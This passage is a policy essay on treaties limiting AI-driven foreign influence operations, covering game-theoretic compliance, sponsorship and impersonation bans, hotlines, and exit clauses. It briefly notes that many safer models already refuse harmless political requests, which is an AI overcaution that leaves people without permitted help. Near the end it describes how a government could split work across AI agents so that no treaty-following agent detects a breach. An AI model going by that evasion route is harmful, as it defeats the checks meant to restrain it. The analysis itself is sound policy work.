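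L depends on how much a government cares about the future. If cooperation is worth 1 a year, and Northland values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's, then L is δ/(1 − δ). That is about 10 when δ is 0.91 and 3 when δ is 0.75. A leader who may lose power next year, or who expects a war, will therefore comply only if the risk of detection is much higher.

In *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs 'Drunken Party' Approach* (2021), the political scientist Joseph Nye applies repeated games of this kind to political interference. In computer tournaments, the best long-run strategy was tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. But a player has to know what that move was, and a government often can't tell whether a rival has run a covert operation.

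The condition g < pL also assumes that Southland never accuses Northland wrongly. Suppose Southland makes a false accusation with probability q, and cooperation then ends as it would after a real breach. Cheating now raises the probability that cooperation ends by only p − q, so the condition becomes g < (p − q)L. With g at 2, L at 10 and p at 0.3, Northland complies if there are no false accusations. If q is 0.15, the expected loss from cheating falls from 3 to 1.5, and Northland gains by cheating. A detector that catches more operations can therefore weaken an agreement if it also produces many more false alarms.

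Each state also contains many decision-makers. Charap and Timofeev (2019), an American and a Russian analyst, warn in *Can Washington and Moscow Agree to Limit Political Interference?* that agencies and individuals in both countries sometimes "freelance" or compete for power and funding. An agency that runs an unauthorised campaign may get most of the gain, while the whole country bears the loss. A leader can also pretend that an operation was unauthorised.

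A state that interferes successfully in an election may avoid punishment. If Northland's candidate wins, Southland's new government has little reason to punish Northland, so the expected penalty shrinks when the gain is largest. Levin (2020), in *How to Manage the Threat of Foreign Election Interference*, found that foreign interventions between 1946 and 2000 raised the favoured side's vote by an average of 3 percentage points. He also estimates that Russian hacking and leaking added about two points to Donald Trump's vote in 2016, enough to decide the election. Nye is more cautious in an essay for the Hoover Institution, calling the result "overdetermined" because many things could have tipped such a close race.

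With AI campaigns, both g and L may be small. Most operations that companies have documented reached few people, so a state gives up little by stopping its own and gains little when a rival stops. A promise to stop would be easy to keep but worth little, unless AI campaigns become more effective.

### Each side wants to ban the other's tool

Governments that control their own media mainly fear open foreign journalism and support for their opponents, while governments with a free press mainly fear covert operations. Each side would like to ban the methods the other uses and keep its own.

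In July 2017, a senior Russian diplomat brought Washington a proposal for a mutual ban on political interference, according to a BuzzFeed News report relayed by PONARS Eurasia. Goldsmith (2017), in *On the Russian Proposal for Mutual Noninterference in Domestic Politics*, quotes an American official's objection that "We would have to give up democracy promotion in Russia". TASS's *US avoids re-committing to non-interference in Russia’s internal affairs* reports that the United States refused again in 2018, when Moscow asked it to reaffirm the promises of 1933.

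*Alternative Approaches to Information-Age Dilemmas* (2020) links disagreements about international law online to differences between individualistic and collectivist political cultures. Governments' interests may be a simpler explanation, since a government that depends on controlling the news has reason to fear foreign reporters whatever its culture.

Two sides with different priorities can often trade, but here the open state doesn't own most of what the closed state wants to silence. Grigsby observes in *Russia Wants a Deal with the United States on Cyber Issues* that the Kremlin treated the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore finance, as a CIA plot. The Kremlin would probably also blame Washington for any newspaper investigation into corruption around Putin, so the United States could keep an agreement and still be accused of breaking it.

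The American government could offer to restrain its own activities. Goldsmith suggested cutting back its "Internet freedom" programmes, which promote free speech abroad and help people get around censorship, if Russia agreed not to interfere in elections. This would harm some Russians who rely on the programmes. The Trump administration has since given up some of this bargaining power. In March 2025, it put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave, apparently without seeking any concession from Russia or China.

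The United States and Russia have also wanted to keep their freedom to interfere. In 1993, both voted against a UN resolution that urged states not to give political parties in other countries "overt or covert support" (Saradzhyan 2020, *US-Russian Non-Interference Pact*).

### How the main designs compare

The table gives rough ratings, and the reasons follow.

| Design | Clarity | Acceptable to rivals? | Can others check it? | Risk to free expression |
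|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on AI propaganda | Low | Not to most democracies | Hardly | High |
| Ban on hidden state sponsorship | Fairly high | Perhaps, with something in return | Sometimes | Low |
| Ban on AI posing as human | High | Perhaps | Easily for known chatbots, rarely for hidden ones | Low |
| Labels on synthetic media | Medium | Perhaps | Partly | Medium |
| Protection for election, emergency and nuclear messages | High | Most likely | The falsehood easily, the sponsor less so | Low |
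| Hotline and right of reply | High | Likely | Easily | Low, unless callers demand removals |
| Common duties on AI developers | Medium | Unlikely | For hosted models only | Medium |
| Agreement among like-minded states | Depends on the text | Rivals stay out | Better among members | Depends on the text |

### A general ban

A ban on all AI propaganda would cover true statements and open campaigns as well as false and covert ones. An embassy might break it by using a chatbot to translate the ambassador's speech. Russia and China might like the wording, since it resembles the "information security" rules they have promoted, but each would expect exceptions for its own media.

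If a democracy proposed such a ban, other states might also rewrite it. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the UN's cybercrime convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls the meeting "another opening for Russia’s information control agenda".

### Hidden sponsors and AI posing as human

A ban on hidden sponsorship would let governments say what they like abroad as long as they identify themselves as the source. Nye proposes this limit in a Hoover Institution essay. It would permit open broadcasts by Russia's RT or China's Xinhua but not secret backing for a radio station or for news on social media. Organisations acting for a state would also have to identify themselves.

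The United States might lose little by giving up covert methods. Knake's *Banning Covert Foreign Election Interference* cites Levin's count of at least 81 American interventions in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, 53 of them covert. In Levin's model, open interventions raised the favoured side's vote by 5.4 points on average and covert ones by 2.2. This doesn't prove that openness works better. Governments tend to choose secrecy when they expect voters to resent their help, so open support might have backfired in those elections.

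Knake wants the United States to begin by banning its own intelligence agencies from covert election interference, backed by a law against spending money on it. It would then seek similar promises from other democracies, and finally talk to Russia. The United States could take the first step without trusting Russia. Economic espionage offers a precedent. The Obama administration publicised its existing policy against stealing secrets for American companies and reached an agreement with China in 2015. By Knake's account, the agreement held until trade relations broke down under President Trump and China had less cooperation left to lose.

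The promise would need careful definitions. An American executive order bans assassination without defining it, and government lawyers have interpreted the word so narrowly that the order did not cover the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. A broad ban can also fail. The charter of the Organization of American States forbids intervention in any form, yet Knake counts 17 elections in which the United States covertly interfered while the charter was in force.

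Charap and Timofeev prefer a political code of conduct to a treaty, because neither side would trust the other to comply and a treaty would probably be impossible to verify. They suggest that each government promise:

- not to publish politically significant information that its agencies have obtained
- not to authorise state bodies, or bodies it funds, to buy political advertisements on social media or run political campaigns through information resources
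- not to judge the quality of an election publicly before international observers report

The third promise would appeal to Moscow, which resents American verdicts on its elections, and would require only a delay from Washington. RAND's *Proposals to Address Political Interference* records unofficial talks on such measures among American, Russian and European experts in 2020 and 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 destroyed most of the trust such talks depended on.

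A rule against AI posing as human would cover different conduct from a rule against hiding its sponsor. A chatbot can admit to being an AI but hide its sponsor, or name its sponsor but claim to be a human press officer. The sponsor's name probably matters more, because an AI can persuade even people who know what it is trying to do. But a false claim to be human is easier to prove, because anyone can ask the chatbot whether it is human and save the answer.

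### Labels on synthetic media

Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*, by Sophie Kent, proposes an international agreement that would require clear labels on AI-made or AI-altered media meant for the public. Governments would have to punish officials, contractors and private actors who deliberately published such media without a label. States that failed to pass laws to do this could face diplomatic pressure, sanctions or tariffs. Kent acknowledges that some states may refuse to join.

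This proposal has a better chance of support than its ambition suggests, because the European Union and China already require some labels at home. But it is a weak answer to influence operations. A "made with AI" label doesn't tell readers who paid for the message, and the agreement would depend on Northland prosecuting its own intelligence officers for following its orders. It would also give hostile governments another charge to bring against dissidents who used AI to disguise a voice and didn't label the recording.

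### Messages that every government needs people to trust

Some false messages are dangerous because people obey the authority they seem to come from. A fake notice from an election office can make people lose their votes, and a cloned voice can send them towards a flood. In a nuclear crisis, a convincing fake video of a president announcing an attack could lead the other side to launch first.

Rivals' interests overlap most here, because no government wants a foreign state to give orders to its population. The incentives to comply are also much stronger than for limits on ordinary propaganda. As an illustration, if the gain from a breach (g) is 2 and the loss if caught (L) is 1,000, because a breach could bring a war, then a chance of detection above 0.002 is enough to deter it. L might be far lower for a government already willing to risk war.

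Elections fit this argument less well, since a government that decides its results in advance has little to fear from a false polling date. Nye argues in his Hoover Institution essay that such a government might still agree to restraint if it feared retaliation elsewhere, such as sanctions or disclosures about its leaders' hidden assets. It could also agree to protect elections abroad in return for protection of emergency messages at home.

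Governments have already tried lists of forbidden targets. In June 2021, President Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. Nye considers the list very broad and reports a worry that it implied anything unlisted could be attacked. He also notes that Russia allegedly attacked Ukraine's power grid shortly after endorsing UN norms against such attacks in 2015. Russia denies the attack. A treaty could keep its list short and state that leaving a target off the list does not permit attacks on it.

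### Hotlines and replies

Security Affairs' *Putin proposes new information security collaboration to US* reports that in September 2020 Putin proposed an agreement on preventing incidents "in the information space". He modeled it on a 1972 agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Grigsby writes that Moscow reportedly used an existing cyber hotline to complain about malicious activity from the United States against the 2014 Sochi Olympics.

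A hotline can reduce false accusations, though it doesn't make covert operations much easier to detect. Southland could ask about a suspicious network before announcing sanctions, and Northland could close it down without admitting responsibility. Saradzhyan suggests that states promise to help investigate complaints that come with evidence. A closed state might use the line to demand the removal of foreign journalism, so the agreement should limit calls to impersonation, state-run accounts and urgent falsehoods.

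The right of correction, which no state is known to have used, would help little against private AI conversations unless someone could reach the people who had them. Platforms can sometimes reach such people. In 2018, Twitter notified about 1.4 million users that they had followed or engaged with accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Under a treaty, states could ask platforms to attach a correction to such notices, but the notices would go out only after investigators had found the operation.

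### Duties on AI developers

States could require developers to investigate suspected influence operations, ban the operators and publish evidence. American companies do some of this voluntarily, and common rules would make it harder for an operator to switch to a more permissive company. But China is unlikely to let its companies expose its own agencies, the United States opposes most international regulation of AI, and the rules would not reach private users of open-weight models. Strict rules could also lead models to refuse harmless political requests, as many of the safer models already do.

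AI developers have their own political interests. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI companies could use their systems to turn the public against limits on AI, and cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. An outside body would therefore need to check which operations a company chose to expose.

### Agreement among like-minded states

An agreement that left out Russia and China could be much more detailed. Members could share evidence, agree on how confident they must be before accusing a state, and impose sanctions together. Knake suggested approaching Brazil, India and Indonesia as well as European allies, to prepare for sanctions on countries that kept interfering covertly. The Council of Europe instrument now under discussion is the closest attempt, although it concentrates on defence.

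Such an agreement would restrain rivals only through the threat of joint sanctions. Its members could also promise not to run covert operations against anyone, including states outside it. They would give up a tool, but they could then answer the charge that they object only to other governments' operations.

Members would still disagree about support for democratic movements. LobeLog's *Regulating Hostile Intervention in Elections* argues that a ban on hostile intervention might give authoritarian governments another excuse to block such support, and that it would be better for donors and recipients to disclose the support. Disclosure works where accepting foreign money is legal, but elsewhere recipients who disclose it can go to prison.

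### Two draft obligations and a labelled chatbot

The ban on hidden sponsorship and the protection of critical messages are the strongest designs. The first could read:

*No party shall conceal its role, or that of anyone it pays or directs, in messages to people in another party's territory about that party's public affairs.*

The sentence leaves out AI on purpose. Charap and Timofeev similarly argue that hacked emails would have done the same harm if someone had taken paper copies from a safe. A rule that covers only AI would also require Southland to prove that AI wrote the messages, not just who was responsible for them.

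Suppose Northland's state-funded broadcaster offers Southlanders a chatbot. Each conversation opens with a notice that the chatbot is an AI paid for by Northland's government. A month before Southland's election, the chatbot argues very persuasively to users that the prime minister's economic policy has failed. This does not break the rule, even if the chatbot changes many votes, though Southland may answer its arguments.

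Northland would be in breach if it supplied the same chatbot to a local news site and paid the site to remove the notice, because it would be concealing its role. It would also be in breach if the notice named a private foundation that only passed on the ministry's money. If a user copied an answer and posted it without the notice, Northland would not be responsible unless it had paid the user to do so.

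The hardest case for an open state is an exiled newspaper whose funding it keeps secret to protect the journalists. The draft would forbid secret funding if the paper wrote about its home country. The paper could comply by telling readers that a foreign government supports it, without naming its staff or its bank. But that admission might discredit the paper, and some democracies would refuse to sign for this reason.

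The second obligation could read:

*No party shall impersonate another party's election, emergency or military authorities, or knowingly give its people false instructions about voting or immediate danger.*

If the labelled chatbot gave the wrong closing time for polling stations because its information was out of date, Northland would not have acted knowingly. But if Southland reported the error through the hotline and Northland did not correct it, the next wrong answer would be a breach. The chatbot could still call the election unfair or urge people to boycott it, since neither is a false instruction.

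Someone would still have to decide what is false. Southland might invent a gas leak and order people indoors to stop a protest, and the chatbot might tell them there was no leak. That answer would be true and therefore lawful. A court could settle the dispute with evidence about the leak, which is much easier than deciding whether a broadcast harmed "good international understanding".

### How should a state be able to leave?

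A way out makes governments more willing to join, but it also lets them leave when restraint becomes inconvenient. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this problem for a treaty capping the computing power used to train AI models. None of the comparable arms-control and environmental treaties in the study specified conditions that would end the whole agreement. They mostly set rules for a single state's withdrawal, sometimes requiring it to explain the extraordinary events that forced it to leave.

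Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods that short. This reasoning doesn't apply to influence operations, which a government can start within days. With four months' notice, Northland could announce its withdrawal in June and legally run covert accounts before a November election. A year's notice would be safer, with a rule that no withdrawal takes effect during a national election campaign.

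A fixed expiry date also makes cheating attractive in the final months, when Northland has little future cooperation left to lose and L therefore falls towards zero. If Southland expects this, it may cheat earlier. Automatic renewal avoids a known last day, and regular review meetings would let the parties revise the rules as AI changes. Without such meetings, a party might try to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal only under strict conditions after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances.

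A political code of conduct needs no exit clause, since a government can stop following it at any time. Charap and Timofeev hope that a public promise would discourage this, but that depends on whether anyone whose opinion the government values would notice or care.

### AI agents that follow treaties

The legal paper *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. If an officer told Northland's agent to create 5,000 personas posing as Southlanders, it would check the order against the treaty and refuse. AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war.

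This could restrain an agency that acted without orders, because its own tools would refuse to help. The paper also argues that an AI agent's actions should legally count as the deploying state's own, so a government couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the software.

Southland would still need to know that Northland's agents follow the treaty and that Northland uses no other agents. *The Closing Window* says major powers may reject intrusive inspections, though it cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons as a partial precedent. But nobody can count every copy of an open-weight model the way START inspectors counted missiles. Northland could also divide the work so that neither of two agents would detect a breach. One agent would write a post about hospital waiting times, another would invent a profile, and an officer would put the two together.

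The proposal also excludes AI agents that private firms deploy, so a contractor could use an ordinary model. It would be more useful to a government that wants to keep its promise and worries about its own agencies than to one trying to catch another state cheating.

### The case for having no treaty

Levin considers a complete ban on election interference "impractical and unenforceable" and wants democracies to make interference less effective instead. They should:

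- punish citizens who knowingly help a foreign government interfere, with sentences up to life in prison
- teach voters to reject candidates who accept such help
- publish convincing evidence of a covert operation as soon as they have it
- ban campaign donations in cryptocurrency
- vote on paper and count by hand

These measures need no agreement with Russia or China, and most of them reduce g, the gain from interfering. Rapid disclosure may be the most useful, because Levin thinks it can remove most of the benefit of a covert operation. But it would require intelligence agencies to reveal secrets, and a government might be tempted to release weak evidence against the opposition shortly before a vote.

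In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek recommends a wider set of domestic measures, including support for independent media, duties for platforms, and narrow criminal laws against impersonation and electoral interference. Unlike a treaty between governments, these would also protect people from domestic deception.

Experts disagree more about sanctions and other threats. Levin writes that no democracy is known to have deterred an electoral intervention. This is weak evidence that deterrence fails, because operations that governments decide against leave little trace. Nye argues in a Hoover Institution essay that the United States never properly tested deterrence in 2016, because domestic politics held back its response. Sanctions have since become a weaker threat against Russia, which already faces so many over Ukraine that another round would add little.

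The domestic approach can also restrict speech. A 2018 American executive order on sanctions defined election interference to include efforts to "undermine public confidence in election processes". An accurate foreign report about a badly run vote count might fit that definition. Long prison sentences for collusion would be dangerous in a country where the government calls its critics foreign agents.

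Levin's plan also conflicts with the proposed ban on hidden sponsorship. He expects that teaching voters to punish candidates who receive open foreign support will push foreign governments towards covert methods, which he considers less effective. Nye and Knake want to push those governments towards openness. A democracy that adopted both policies would ask foreign governments to identify themselves while teaching its voters to punish any candidate those governments openly supported.

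Domestic defences also take time to work. Voters can take years to learn to distrust fake accounts, and an agency can take weeks to expose a campaign. A forged order to launch missiles might do its damage in minutes, so two nuclear rivals would benefit from a direct line and a promise not to imitate each other's commanders, even if they agreed on nothing else.
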